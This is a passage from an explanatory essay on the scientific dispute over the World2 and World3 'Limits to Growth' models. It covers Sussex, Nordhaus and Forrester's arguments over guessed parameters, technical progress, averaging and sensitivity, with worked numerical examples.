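In their response, the Meadows team accused the Sussex group of attacking "the straw man of perfection". *The Limits to Growth* had already said that people make decisions with long-term effects every day, that these decisions "cannot wait for perfect models and total understanding", and that society should therefore build and use the best models it can make now.

This is a good answer to Sinclair. Refusing to recommend a safe level for a pollutant until its effects are known is also a policy, since factories will go on emitting it in the meantime. It is a weaker answer to Cole and Curnow, who had asked for firm evidence, not perfection. One careful study of a heavily polluted region, though far from perfect, would have improved on what the team had. When a problem is urgent, people have to act on some estimate, but the urgency does not make a guess more accurate.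 A government in a hurry can still ask whether World3's estimate is better than its own.

In *The Unavoidable A Priori*, a paper comparing schools of computer modeling, Donella Meadows argued that every decision rests on some model, usually a set of unspoken assumptions in somebody's head. Critics can inspect written equations, she argued, and a computer works out their consequences without mistakes in logic. She admitted that very few computer models had all the advantages she listed.

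The Sussex group compared World3 with the model that good data would have made possible, while she compared it with a minister's real alternative in 1972, a hunch about pollution that nobody could check. This does not show that the computer model is better than the hunch. A program can calculate correctly from a bad number and still give a wrong result. People also know things that are hard to put into equations, and *Groping in the dark*, by Meadows and colleagues, lists knowledge of motives and values among the strengths of mental models.

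The team also replied that the critics had applied the wrong standard. In their view, the Sussex group's philosophy of modeling aimed at precise, short-term prediction, while World3 was meant to show general tendencies. William Page, one of the Sussex authors, also read World3 this way, writing that the MIT group "are not attempting to predict the future". Meadows later generalized this defense by distinguishing three uses of models: understanding a problem in general terms, choosing between broad policies, and working out detailed instructions for carrying a policy out. She considered numerical precision unnecessary and probably unattainable at the stage of general understanding.

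*The Limits to Growth* went beyond general understanding and recommended holding population and industrial capital constant. In the scenario that Hecox describes, both are stable before the end of the twentieth century. Meadows herself said that choosing between policies requires more precision than general understanding does, although she thought the emphasis should still be qualitative. Whether growth had to stop by 2000 or could safely continue to 2040 depended on two disputed numbers, the size of the resource stock and the amount of pollution nature could absorb.

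Another reply is that leaving a variable out of a model amounts to assuming it has no effect. Donella Meadows used this argument to defend the team's guesses, and it goes back to Forrester's first book on system dynamics, *Industrial Dynamics* (1961).

Forrester's argument works well against Sinclair's proposal to treat pollution as a purely local matter because no precise world data existed. In a world model, that would mean assuming that pollution has no effect on world population or food supply. But most of the Sussex objections did not call for leaving pollution out. Cole and Curnow could agree that pollution has some effect and still ask why the multiplier at a pollution level of 60 should be 0.75 and not 0.94, which Forrester's argument does not help answer.

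The argument can also count against World3. Cole and Curnow found it "particularly suspect" that the models left out some of the ways economies, technologies and societies adapt to trouble. If leaving something out means assuming it has no effect, World3 assumed that these responses had none, which nearly everyone knew to be wrong. The Meadows team disputed that it had left technology out, and the two groups disagreed about how to represent technology. Under Forrester's rule, however, both groups should include what they believe matters.

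Ten years later, global modelers still disagreed about what to do when data on a crucial part of a system are missing. In their 1982 book, Meadows and colleagues listed this among the points on which participants at the conference it covered had agreed to disagree. The book opens with a fable about two colleagues looking for a lost key, which stands for the solution to the world's problems. One complains of sparse data and unwarranted assumptions. The other replies that he is groping in the dark while his friend stands in the light, trying to move the lamppost closer to where the key might be. The fable is kinder to the critic than the earlier talk of straw men, and moving the lamppost closer fairly describes what Cole and Curnow wanted when they asked for better statistics.

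### Single curves and false precision

None of these replies addresses how guesses are presented in World3. Freeman warned that the apparent neutrality of a computer model is "as illusory as it is persuasive", and Keith Pavitt, also of the Sussex group, observed that people tend to believe predictions, whose conclusions then "creep into the collective psyche". Nordhaus similarly criticized "a spurious and misleading precision" in the same year.

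*The Limits to Growth* warned readers not to take its graphs as exact predictions, but the model itself contains no such warnings. The program stores both the food multiplier of 1 at subsistence, which is true by definition, and the pollution multiplier of 0.75, which is a guess, as numbers in a table. Once the computer has multiplied them, nobody can tell from the result which one was a guess.

The graphs have the same fault, since each variable appears as a single line. In the life expectancy example, World3's table gives 39.5 years, while the assumptions about shape and the imagined field study allow anything from about 23 to 50. A reader who sees only the line cannot tell that a result ten years higher would not have surprised the modelers. The team could have met this objection without changing its guesses, by drawing bands around the lines or printing several runs for each uncertain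 curve. That would have made the book less striking, but it would have shown readers which parts of the collapse depended on made-up numbers.

### The reassessments of 2025

Two studies published in 2025 returned to the Sussex book, and both judged its optimism about technology harshly. Adrian Smith and Adrian Ely, who work at the Sussex unit today, focused mainly on the politics of technology and the position of poorer countries. Their predecessors had criticized *The Limits to Growth* for neglecting inequality between nations, and had hoped that social and technical change would bring a fairer world. In Smith and Ely's account, as MacNeil reports it, the rise of neoliberalism ended that hope, but the belief that technology could separate economic growth from environmental collapse survived and has been prominent in policy ever since. They concluded that the earlier group's techno-optimism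 "has not aged well".

MacNeil argues that the Sussex group fetishized data precision when they judged the MIT model, then set that standard aside for their own assumption of technical progress. He thinks both habits passed into innovation studies. As evidence of the first, he points to Freeman's 1974 textbook on industrial innovation, which has a long appendix on measurement, and to the Sussex unit's influence on official statistics. But he also notes that Freeman already had a strong reputation in that field before the dispute, so the interest in measurement may have shaped the criticism of World3 more than the other way around.

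"Fetish" is a loaded word, and MacNeil is open about his commitment to a post-growth economy. He also concedes that the Sussex group was justified in criticizing the numbers. His phrase conflates precision with evidence, which the critics could ask for separately. A study showing that a certain kind of pollution shortens lives by between 5 and 30 percent would be evidence, though very imprecise. World3's 0.75 is given to two decimal places but had no such study behind it. Much of what Cole and Curnow wanted was evidence, and it is hard to see why that was a fault. The charge fits Sinclair better, since he treated uncertainty about harm as a reason to hold back from recommendations.

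MacNeil's charge of a double standard is more convincing. The Sussex group wrote that it was "not unreasonable" to expect fusion power to provide almost unlimited cheap energy within thirty years, and that if fusion took longer, oil sands, oil shale and coal could still be turned into fuel. MacNeil points out that more than fifty years later, workable fusion power still does not exist, and extracting oil from sands has done serious environmental damage. The group conceded that some of its changes to the model might seem over-optimistic, but defended them as a counterweight to the MIT team's pessimism.

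One real difference between the two sets of guesses is that economists could measure past technical progress but had no data on the harm from pollution at 60 times the 1970 level. Ross cited estimates by Nordhaus and his Yale colleague James Tobin that showed technical progress growing exponentially. But the Sussex group's argument required progress to continue for another century in mining, farming and pollution control together. Past rates could not guarantee this, just as copper costs before 1970 could not show what the last third of the world's copper would cost.

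## Nordhaus's test of single curves and Forrester's reply

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale in his early thirties, complained that data were missing. He also plotted a relationship that Forrester had assumed on the same chart as figures for real countries, and the figures ran the opposite way to the curve. Forrester replied that the chart compared two different things, so the dispute became about whether anybody can test a single curve from a world model.

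### The case against World2

In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, Nordhaus (1973) criticized World2, the model in Forrester's book. He counted 43 variables joined by 22 nonlinear relationships and several linear ones, and wrote that "not a single relationship or variable" came from data or empirical studies. He argued that most scientists would want evidence for either a model's assumptions or its predictions, whereas Forrester seemed content with "subjective plausibility". In an interview with Oltmans, he said that until someone verified or refuted the model, it could as well refer to an ant colony or life on Mars.

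The precision of the results bothered Nordhaus as much as their source. In World2, the world's material standard of living peaked in 1990, and the forecasts ran for 130 years. Long-run economic forecasts had mostly done badly, and he saw no reason to take this one seriously when Forrester had offered no data or economic theory to support it.

Nordhaus told Oltmans that he was talking mainly about World2 because it was the only model generally available. When he extended a point to the Meadows model, he added "I think". He was less careful later in *World Modelling from the Bottom Up* (1975), where he referred readers in a footnote to the 1973 paper for his objections to both kinds of model.

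Some of those objections also apply to World3, which has no prices and relies on plausible guesses where data do not exist. The claim that no relationship came from data does not apply, because the Meadows team fitted some curves to observations, including the one for services.

### Population growth and living standards

The chart compares Forrester's assumption in World2's population equations with figures for several countries. It plots the net birth rate (births minus deaths) against gross national product (GNP) per person, which Nordhaus used as a proxy for World2's material standard of living. Forrester's curve rises with living standards, but in the countries shown, population growth was lower where people were richer. Ugo Bardi, a chemist at the University of Florence, reprints the chart in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018).

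If prosperity always speeds up population growth, any gain in living standards brings more people to share it, until everyone is back at the edge of starvation. Economists have known this argument since Malthus. If prosperity instead slows population growth, the population can stop growing while people stay rich. Nordhaus told Oltmans that he had tried this second assumption in a simplified version of World2, and that with a constant or slightly shrinking population, people became richer than they had ever been.

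In the listing printed in *World Dynamics*, doubling the material standard of living from its 1970 level, with everything else unchanged, lowers births from 40 to 34 a year per thousand people, so Forrester had not assumed that richer people have more babies. The doubling also lowers deaths from 28 to just under 20, so births minus deaths rise from 12 to about 14 per thousand.

World3 has no single curve of this kind. Higher incomes reduce the number of children people want, but also pay for food and health services that lengthen lives. Because families adjust slowly, rising income can speed up population growth for a time and slow it later. Nordhaus's chart is therefore a weak test of the Meadows team's assumptions, even if it is a fair test of Forrester's.

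### Partial and total effects

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, denied that Nordhaus's test was fair. World2's curve gives the partial effect of living standards on population growth, with food, crowding and pollution held constant. The data give the total effect, because in real countries all of these change together. They wrote that Nordhaus had ignored the other variables and so "erroneously asserts that the model is inconsistent with the data".

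An invented example shows that they had a point. Suppose that population growth, in people per thousand a year, follows this rule:

growth = 20 + 2 × income − 5 × crowding

In a hypothetical set of countries, each unit of income adds 2 to growth, each unit of crowding subtracts 5, and richer countries are also more crowded.

| Country | Income | Crowding | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 17 |
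| B | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 11 |

On a chart of growth against income, these countries form a line that falls by 3 for each unit of income. The partial effect of income is still +2. It disappears from view because each extra unit of income comes with an extra unit of crowding:

total effect = 2 + (−5 × 1) = −3

A rising line for the partial effect, drawn on the same chart, would show the mismatch that Nordhaus saw, even though the rule it represents is exactly right. Nordhaus's chart therefore could not refute Forrester's curve.

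It could not confirm the curve either. The same three countries fit a rule in which crowding does nothing and income lowers growth directly:

growth = 20 − 3 × income

These data also fit a rule in which income adds 10 and crowding subtracts 13. Any two effects that add up to −3 fit equally well, so we cannot determine the partial effect of income from these data. Yet Forrester and colleagues claimed that Nordhaus's figures "support the validity" of World2's assumptions.

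They based this on a run of the complete model, in which the simulated relationship between population growth and GNP had roughly the shape of the historical one. Forrester preferred this kind of test. According to Hecox, Forrester checked World2's intuitive relationships by running the model from 1900 to 1970 and seeing whether it followed the historical pattern. As with the lifetime of industrial capital, a good fit does not show that each number is right, because all three rules in the example reproduce the data perfectly.

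Another difficulty with the reply is that World2 has few other variables that could explain why population growth is lower in rich countries. In the example, the explanation is crowding. In World2 it has to be food, crowding or pollution, and food works in the wrong direction, since better-fed people in the model have more children and live longer. So the reply has to rely on crowding and pollution to lower growth in rich countries. Girls' schooling and contraception are more obvious explanations, but World2 includes neither. Nordhaus could have accepted the distinction between partial and total effects and still asked which of Forrester's other variables lowered growth in those countries.

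### Checking a partial curve

The choice between the rules matters only when income and crowding don't rise together. For a fourth country, D, with an income of 3 and crowding of 1, the first rule predicts growth of 21 per thousand, and the rule without crowding predicts 11. A government that wanted to raise incomes without more crowding would need to know which rule was right.

World models are meant for such cases, because they simulate untried policies and unprecedented conditions. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique published by the research organization RAND, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the case for using their model in this way.

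Country D also suggests a way to check a partial curve, which is to find places where only one influence changed, such as a thinly populated country that suddenly struck oil. One such country would be enough to decide between the rules in the example if nothing else differed. Other things always differ, so researchers would need many countries and statistical methods to separate the influences. This is difficult but possible for living standards and population growth, but it was impossible for World3's curve linking pollution to lifespan at the pollution levels that mattered, because the world had never reached them.

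Forrester's method came from his work with companies. Sterman (2018), in *System dynamics at sixty*, describes it as closer to anthropology than to a survey, because the modeler spends time where people make decisions, watches them, and asks what rules they follow. A manager at an appliance plant can explain how many workers the company hires when orders pile up. Parents can say how many children they want, but they would struggle to say how that number would change if the world were twice as rich and no more crowded. Sterman, who works in Forrester's tradition, agrees that modelers should include unmeasured variables but admits that this leaves open how to identify and test their effects.

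Forrester was right that Nordhaus had compared a partial effect with a total one. But he could have defended any curve the same way, even one five times as steep, as long as another curve made up the difference. If neither comparisons between countries nor historical records can count against a single curve, its author needs to say what evidence could. Forrester and his colleagues defended the model as a whole, but the individual curves were still based on the judgment of the person who drew them.

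### Bardi's defense of Forrester

Bardi thinks that Nordhaus failed to understand system dynamics. He repeats Forrester's reply about the chart and adds that Myrtveit reached the same conclusion in *The World Model Controversy* (2005). Myrtveit also classified the larger dispute as a mixture of disagreements about facts, theories, principles and values. The argument over the chart is mostly about principles, since both sides could accept every figure on it and still disagree about what it tested.

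The phrase "without data" in the title of Nordhaus's paper annoyed Bardi most. Bardi points out that Forrester and the Meadows team both said they had calibrated their models to historical data, although they left the data off their graphs to keep them clear. He also notes that the Sussex group examined the models' data in detail and never said the models lacked data. This is a good answer to the literal charge, but a weaker defense of World2, because Bardi switches between World2 and World3 and at one point explains Forrester's equations by describing how World3 works.

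Bardi mainly defends World2 by comparing it with Newton's law of gravity, which Newton did not find by fitting a curve to data either. Newton thought of a plausible law, calculated how planets would move if it were true, and found that they did move that way. Bardi concedes that World2 is far more approximate, but a larger difference is that Newton's law could more easily have failed its test. It has one constant and has to fit every planet and moon. World2 has 22 nonlinear relationships, and Forrester compared it with seventy years in which most things grew smoothly. Many quite different models could have passed that test, so Bardi asks too much in requiring Nordhaus to show that World2 was "totally unable to describe reality".

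Nordhaus also complained that doubling both blast furnaces and ore fields in World2 would quadruple the output of pig iron. Bardi replies that Nordhaus was again looking at one equation by itself, and that the rest of the model would correct the result. This reply is weaker. If an equation multiplies capital by a factor that doubles when resources double, then doubling both does quadruple output. Other equations may prevent this from ever happening in a run, but they do not make the equation a correct description of a steel industry. The distinction between partial and total effects does not help here, because the complaint is about the output an equation gives when all its inputs are known.

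Bardi also blames the *Economic Journal*. He writes in a 2018 article that it refused to print Forrester's reply, which came out in *Policy Sciences*, where few economists saw it. But according to the book he excerpts in the same article, there is no record of Forrester asking the journal to print it, and a refusal only "seems probable".

### Nordhaus's later work

In 1975 Nordhaus made a more constructive proposal while reviewing a world model by the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina. He preferred this model to the earlier ones, partly because the foundation had used statistics to estimate the model's constants. He suggested that modelers give each uncertain constant a range of values with probabilities attached, and then calculate the range of results. In the invented example, if the partial effect of income could range from −3 to +2, and the effect of crowding adjusts to fit the three countries,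 growth in country D could be anywhere from 11 to 21.

Unlike the demand in his 1973 paper, this one allows guesses, provided that the modeler admits how uncertain they are. Donella Meadows wanted to vary her guesses for much the same reason. But Nordhaus thought the calculation would be too expensive for models with hundreds of constants, which he called "simply too big to evaluate". Computers have since become much cheaper, and Heath and colleagues have attached margins of error to World3's inputs.

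Nordhaus returned to the subject when the Meadows team published *Beyond the Limits*. In *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992), he discussed World3 this time and thanked Dennis and Donella Meadows for their comments. He still made the accusation of measurement without data, although Bardi reads the paper as a retreat in which it has disappeared. Nordhaus wrote that the equations and definitions seemed "invented de novo" instead of building on existing knowledge, and he complained again that nobody had tried to estimate the equations from actual data.

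He conceded that the team seemed to have calibrated some equations to data, including the one for population, and that it had documented the model with unusual care. Both concessions were about World3, so in making them he took back nothing he had said about World2. Bardi also cites, as evidence of a retreat, a remark that neither the model's creators nor its critics had fully understood it. Nordhaus had said much the same in 1974, when he told Oltmans that anyone who builds a model like Forrester's does not "have a prayer" of understanding it.

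Nordhaus's most important concession was that critics would have gone too far if they had claimed that the pessimistic scenario could not happen. He called the dispute "ultimately an empirical matter" that depended on quantities such as how easily capital can replace scarce resources and how fast technology improves.

Nordhaus illustrated how growth could end with a pollutant that builds up in proportion to output and that nature slowly removes. He supposed that a catastrophe would follow if the carbon dioxide in the air rose by 600 billion tons of carbon. If each ton stays in the air for about 120 years, nature would remove 600/120 = 5 billion tons a year at that level. Since about two-thirds of emissions stay in the air at first, the world could safely emit 7.5 billion tons a year, a quarter more than it did in 1992. If emissions per unit of output could not fall, output could also grow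 by only a quarter. World3's pollution sector works similarly, but Nordhaus chose a single pollutant with a natural unit and measured rates. He still had to assume the level at which catastrophe begins, and he said that nobody had shown his assumptions to be realistic.

The same paper shows how hard it can be to match a model's variables to published statistics. *Beyond the Limits* described a sustainable world with industrial output of $350 per person, and compared its material comforts to those of Europe in 1990. Nordhaus took industrial output to mean GNP and found the figure too low by a factor of 58. Dennis Meadows told him that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus recalculated and got a factor of 11, but objected that the model did not include the production of consumer goods. Although the variable was expressed in dollars, the two men still could not agree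 on which published series it corresponded to.

Nordhaus also used a tiny population model to question whether rough numbers are enough to find a behavior mode. Depending on the constants, the model's output grew exponentially, swung up and down regularly, or fluctuated without ever repeating. This is a fair warning about nonlinear models in general, but only runs of World3 can show whether it is as sensitive to its constants.

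Nordhaus's own work on climate change later drew an objection much like Forrester's. Steve Keen, an economist at University College London, wrote a fierce attack on climate economics that Willer (2023) submitted to the Oregon legislature. Keen quotes the demands for evidence in Nordhaus's 1973 paper and accuses him of failing to meet them. In 1991, for example, Nordhaus classed about 87 percent of American output as negligibly affected by climate change. Keen reads him as doing so largely because the work happens indoors. Keen also criticizes other economists, including Robert Mendelsohn, for using differences between warm and cool places today to predict the effects of global warming. Florida and North Dakota are both poorer than New York, but temperature is only one of many reasons, and none of these states' figures come from a world in which every place had warmed at once.

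## The missing responses: technology and social adaptation

Nordhaus and the Sussex group also objected to what the models left out. When copper runs short, its price rises, manufacturers switch to aluminum, and governments may subsidize recycling. World3 has no prices or governments, and in the standard run its recycling and pollution control never improve. If leaving something out means giving it no effect, as Forrester held, then the Meadows team had implicitly assumed a yearly improvement of zero percent. As MacNeil reports, Freeman wrote that "technical changes are at the heart of our differences".

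### Improvement as a yearly rate

The Sussex researchers added continuous technical progress to the model and ran it again. Freeman reported that progress in every sector had the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes which the model otherwise predicts".

A calculation with the resource stock alone shows how this can happen. World3 starts with enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Suppose that output grows by 4 percent a year, and that engineers reduce the resources needed for each unit of output by a fixed percentage every year. Resource use then grows at the difference between the two rates. If that difference is *n* (0.02 for 2 percent), the supply lasts

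ln(1 + 250 × *n*) / *n* years.

| Yearly saving per unit of output | Yearly change in resource use | Supply lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4% | 60 years |
| 2% | +2% | 90 years |
| 3% | +1% | 125 years |
| 4% | 0% | 250 years |
| 4.4% | −0.4% | Forever |

Reducing resource use per unit of output by 2 percent a year delays the limit by only thirty years. The limit disappears when the annual reduction exceeds the growth rate of output by at least 0.4 percentage points, because resource use then shrinks fast enough that cumulative use never exceeds the stock.

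The Meadows team instead introduced efficiency in a single step. *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes one set of policies in which resource use per unit of output falls to a quarter of its 1970 level. A supply that would have lasted 250 years at constant output would then last 1,000 years, or about 93 years if output grows at 4 percent a year. The single step therefore delays depletion about as long as an efficiency improvement of 2 percent a year, and neither removes the limit while output keeps growing at 4 percent.

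The team answered the Sussex runs with some sarcasm, writing that it was hardly surprising that exponential growth became possible once someone added "exponential technologies" to the model. They were right, provided that the technologies improve faster than output grows. But the critics could have replied that the team's own result was equally unsurprising, since exponential growth against a fixed stock is certain to end.

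Other critics made their changes to World2. In a 1972 note in *Science*, Robert Boyd added technology as a new stock that raised food production and reduced pollution and resource use as it grew. He also made births fall as people became richer. The altered model produced lasting prosperity. Boyd wanted to represent the optimists' whole view of the world, so he changed technology and births together, and his result does not show which mattered more. Hecox cites the note for its discussion of the "ideological poles" of the debate. Nordhaus found that simple changes to World2's assumptions about population, technical change or substitution usually gave a much more hopeful result.

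### Technologies already in World3

The Meadows team denied that it had forgotten technology. MacNeil thinks the clearest account is in the 2004 update, which explains that World3 had always included health care, birth control, better farming, and the discovery and substitution of resources. Users could switch on other technologies at a date they chose: recycling and efficient use of resources, pollution control, protection against erosion, and unusually large increases in yields. The team had left these off because it did not think they were proven or that everyone who could pay for them would readily adopt them. In *Beyond the Limits*, too, technology advances in the default scenario "according to established patterns".

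According to OTA, however, World3 assumed that technology could not substitute for resources. Both descriptions are partly right. The large initial stock and the flat beginning of the extraction cost table allow for discovery and substitution. But in the standard run, once the stock is low, no technology can enlarge it or bring the extraction cost back down.

The team also tested optimistic assumptions, which OTA lists as twice the resources, unlimited nuclear power with extensive recycling, strict pollution control, twice the farm yield, and perfectly effective voluntary birth control. In some runs population and industry climbed higher before they fell, but no combination of these technologies delayed the collapse beyond 2100. Most of the changes provided a one-time gain, which continued growth soon uses up.

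### Delays and costs

In their response to the Sussex book, the modelers called technology "socially determined, discontinuous, infinitely varied, and delayed" and complained that the Sussex group treated it as a "cost free, purely beneficial, miraculous force". Jhirad, Lowe and Strigini (1975), in *The Limits to Capitalist Growth*, quote a stronger version of the argument, in which the simulated worlds collapse because of the "accumulated costs and side-effects of technical successes".

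By the 2004 version, World3 could represent technology that responds to problems. If pollution rises above a target, for example, engineers begin to reduce the pollution from each unit of output by up to 4 percent a year. The improvements take about 20 years to come into use, and they require capital, so industry needs more investment for the same output. Similar rules govern resource use and farm yields.

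The delay matters even when technology improves faster than output grows. Suppose output rises by 3 percent a year and, after a 20-year wait, pollution per unit begins to fall by 4 percent a year. Emissions increase by about 80 percent during the wait. They then decline by just over 1 percent a year and take more than fifty years to return to their original level, and long-lived pollutants build up in the meantime.

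Cleaner technology slows growth directly when it requires more capital. In the earlier calculation, industry needed 3 dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and its capital grew by 5.2 percent a year. If cleaner technology raises the capital needed to 3.60 dollars, growth drops to 3.1 percent. At about 5.20 dollars, growth stops because all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines.

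Herrington (2022) describes what happens when the model uses all these technologies together. They prevent an outright collapse but take so many resources that too few remain for farming, health and education, and some decline follows. People are best off in a different scenario, where they stop pursuing industrial growth and prioritize health, education, pollution control and efficient technology. These results depend on the team's estimates of how fast technology can improve, how long it takes to spread and what it costs. But critics could now dispute stated figures of 4 percent for improvement and 20 years for spread, whereas the earlier assumption of zero had been unstated.

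### Evidence for the rates

The historical record supported the Sussex group's objection to assuming a zero rate of technical progress. Miners had learned to work poorer deposits and manufacturers had found substitutes for scarce materials, and there was no reason to expect them to stop in 1970. Pavitt concluded that the crisis in the models would not occur if past trends in social, political and technical change continued.

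Technology can remove a fixed limit only if the world uses less of a resource every year while producing more, which economists call absolute decoupling. MacNeil cites Jason Hickel and Giorgos Kallis, who wrote in 2020 that there was no empirical evidence that the world could achieve this for resource use. If they are right, a realistic rate of improvement would have delayed World3's resource crisis by decades, perhaps by more than a century, but would not have prevented it. The delay would still have mattered a great deal, because The Limits to Growth called for growth to stop before 2000.

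The evidence about pollution was more mixed. Ross had pointed out that existing controls already worked well against many individual pollutants, but World3 needs one rate for all long-lived pollutants, and nobody had measured that. Progress in one sector can also cause damage in another. Hecox mentions radiation, waste heat and disrupted ecosystems among the side effects of new sources of energy and materials. Adding up separate rates for mining, farming and pollution control may therefore count some gains without the damage they cause.

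Freeman suggested that research and development could serve as an "insurance policy" against the limits. That is a good reason to fund research, but a modeler cannot derive a rate of technological progress from it.

### Running the model from other dates

Cole and Curnow also tried running the model backward. If its equations describe how the world works, they ought to lead from the conditions of 1970 back to those of 1900. Turner (2014) accepts the Sussex review's finding that World3 could not do this, but objects that a model does not need to run backward to run forward properly.

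Turner's objection is sound because of how World3's delays work. With a delay constant of 20 years, a 36 percent error in a delayed figure's 1900 value shrinks to about 1 percent by 1970. Running the model backward reverses this, so a 1 percent error in 1970 grows to 36 percent by 1900. A tiny mistake in the starting values can therefore make a backward run go badly wrong, even if every equation is correct. But the same arithmetic also weakens the modelers' own test. Since large errors in 1900 fade by 1970, a good match in 1970 is weak evidence that the 1900 values were right.

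Turner also reports Bardi's view that the Sussex review judged a nonlinear model by the standards of simple linear ones. This cannot fully explain the backward runs, because the delay in the example is linear and still goes wrong when run in reverse.

Starting the model earlier and running it forward is a fairer test. In *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, the blogger eoinaldo credits the technology writer Kevin Kelly with observing that World3 collapses about a century into a run that starts in 1600 or 1800.

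The simplified growth rate for capital shows how this could happen. At 5.2 percent a year, capital grows about 160-fold in a century. Suppose industrial capital in 1800 was really a twentieth of its 1900 level. Capital in the model would grow twentyfold in 59 years, so the model would reach the conditions of 1900 in 1859, and everything that follows, including the collapse, would come about forty years early.

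The modelers could reply that they chose their constants for the twentieth century and that nobody should expect them to fit the nineteenth. But they would then be conceding part of the critics' case. If the constants don't fit the century before, they may not fit the century after either, and technology is an obvious reason why they would change.

### Prices and political reactions

The growing cost of extraction in World3 resembles a rising price, except that nobody in the standard run responds by using less of the resource for each unit of output. The Club of Rome's second project did experiment with prices. Mihajlo Mesarovic in Cleveland and Eduard Pestel in Hannover built the World Integrated Model, and OTA describes three of its runs for oil:

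- **A low, fixed price.** The world uses up its oil before it has developed substitutes, and the rich countries suffer a catastrophic economic decline.
- **A price that rises gradually to an "optimal" level.** Substitutes arrive in time, and both exporters and importers do better.
- **A price above that level.** Every region is worse off.

In these runs, adding prices changed the outcome, but it helped only if prices rose early enough for people to prepare.

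According to Hecox, the critics expected that pollution would become intolerable in particular places, that people there would demand political action, and that technology would follow. Economic growth might even help, since richer people want cleaner surroundings. Hecox agrees that *The Limits to Growth* included no such process, but he faults the critics for ignoring the time societies take to recognize a problem whose worst effects lie in the future.

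The Meadows team had tested the effect of delaying social and technological changes. In the run that OTA describes, families average two children, industrial output per person stays at its 1975 level, and resource use and pollution per unit of output fall to a quarter of their 1970 levels. Capital also goes into growing food and protecting the soil, and machines last longer. If these changes begin in 1975, population levels off at about six billion around 2050. If they begin in 2000, food and resource shortages develop before 2100. The team had therefore included social change as something for the user to switch on, like recycling, and had not tried to predict when people would act.

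There were signs that people were already limiting births. Hecox quotes a critic who found that fertility had begun to decline in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate data. Some optimists thought that vigorous programs could lower births further, even in poor countries, whereas World3 mostly ties family size to economic conditions. Hecox notes that such a slowdown alone would not prevent the predicted catastrophe, because the population would still become much larger before it stopped growing.

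Jahoda expected "purposeful adaptive processes" to alter the course of events and believed that people's inventiveness in changing social arrangements had no limits. She also thought that tackling current problems might prove the doomsday curves wrong. The Meadows team hoped for much the same. Their standard run shows what happens without a major change, and they had published it to bring one about. They disagreed with Jahoda over whether the change would come in time without such a warning. Running World3 could not settle this, because the date of the response was one of the model's inputs.

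Some of the omissions made the future look better. According to Resilience's *Re-reading The Limits to Growth*, the team thought World3 was too optimistic in many respects, partly because it lacked social limits such as corruption, crime and protest. By Forrester's rule, leaving these out also meant assuming they had zero effect. Nobody knows whether adding every missing response, good and bad, would have made the collapse milder or more severe.

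### One population for the whole world

Jhirad and colleagues, writing from the political left, thought that modeling the world as a single population concealed the most important political decisions. They also thought that the World3 team, by estimating the effects of growth from differences between countries, had assumed the rest of the world would develop as the United States had. OTA records that some critics thought the proposal to stop growth would protect the rich countries, while others thought it implied leveling the world's incomes. World3 could not show which was right because it does not distinguish rich people from poor people.

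Averaging also changes the numbers. Suppose that the world has twice as much food per person as subsistence requires, so that World3's food multiplier is 1.2. Now suppose that a third of the people eat five times the subsistence amount and everyone else eats half of it. The world average is still twice subsistence, but the multipliers are 1.4 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, and their average is

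(1.4 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.8.

If the two groups in the earlier example differed in nothing else, average life expectancy would fall from 50.6 years to 33.7. Two-thirds of the population would be starving in a world treated as well fed in the model. The error arises because the food curve flattens, so a fifth helping lengthens a rich person's life much less than the missing half shortens a poor person's.

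The real income gap was at least as wide as the food gap in this example. Meadows, Randers and Meadows wrote in the synopsis of their 2004 update that the richest fifth of the world's people had 85 percent of its GNP. That is about 23 times as much per person as the other four-fifths had.

Later modelers divided the world into regions. The World Integrated Model has ten, which trade with one another, so it can represent conflicts of interest. In a run that continues past trends, starvation kills a catastrophic number of people in South Asia. If the United States restricts food exports to keep its own prices down, the deaths begin sooner and spread more widely. The Fundación Bariloche built its model partly in reply to World3, whose early results had angered a mostly Latin American audience in Rio de Janeiro. The audience felt that the crisis had already arrived for two-thirds of humanity.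 The foundation set out to show that poor regions could meet their people's basic needs mainly with their own resources.

Such detail makes the shortage of data worse. By its creators' count, the World Integrated Model contains more than 100,000 equations, compared with about 150 in World3. When the US military developed its own version with more regions, its analysts found no reliable data for many of the new ones. Nobody had measured the curve relating pollution to lifespan for even one population, and a modeler who splits that population into ten may need ten curves.

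In *Intégration d'une dimension sociale dans World3*, a master's thesis from Montreal, Kessous (2026) divided World3's population into three income groups and gave each a different level of industrial consumption, using carbon emissions as evidence for the differences. In this model, ecological collapse comes sooner when the population as a whole grows richer. When it grows poorer, the physical system holds up better, but essential social functions suffer. Kessous concludes that people in a materially poorer world could still have a decent life if they planned their use of resources and favored farming, health, education and research.

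The first result follows largely from the design, since richer groups consume more by assumption. How much sooner the collapse comes depends on the consumption figures. Kessous holds these constant, although technology or changing habits could alter them over a century, and lists this among the model's main limitations, along with a risk of double counting and a problem in balancing the accounts for matter and energy. The three groups also address only part of the old objection. They show how unequal consumption affects the world's resources, but the critics had also asked who would bear the losses and how those people would respond.

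Global models still represent such behavior poorly. In *Towards modelling the World-Earth System* (2026), Prawitz, Schwarz and colleagues reviewed 314 global-scale studies that link society and the environment in both directions. They found that social and cultural processes beyond economic optimization, such as learning from others and changing norms, remain systematically underrepresented.

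## Whether changing the uncertain numbers changes the outcome

The Sussex group and Robert Boyd eliminated the collapse by changing a world model's equations. Other researchers changed only the numbers. Their approach tests the modelers' strongest defense, which is that even guesses are good enough to show a behavior mode if the mode stays the same when the numbers change.

Suppose the true value of a multiplier could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.95. If population overshoots and collapses at every value in that range, we can conclude that it will collapse without knowing the true value. But if population levels off when the multiplier is 0.95, the conclusion depends on the guess. The defense is therefore a claim about what World3 does, and anyone with a copy of the program can check it.

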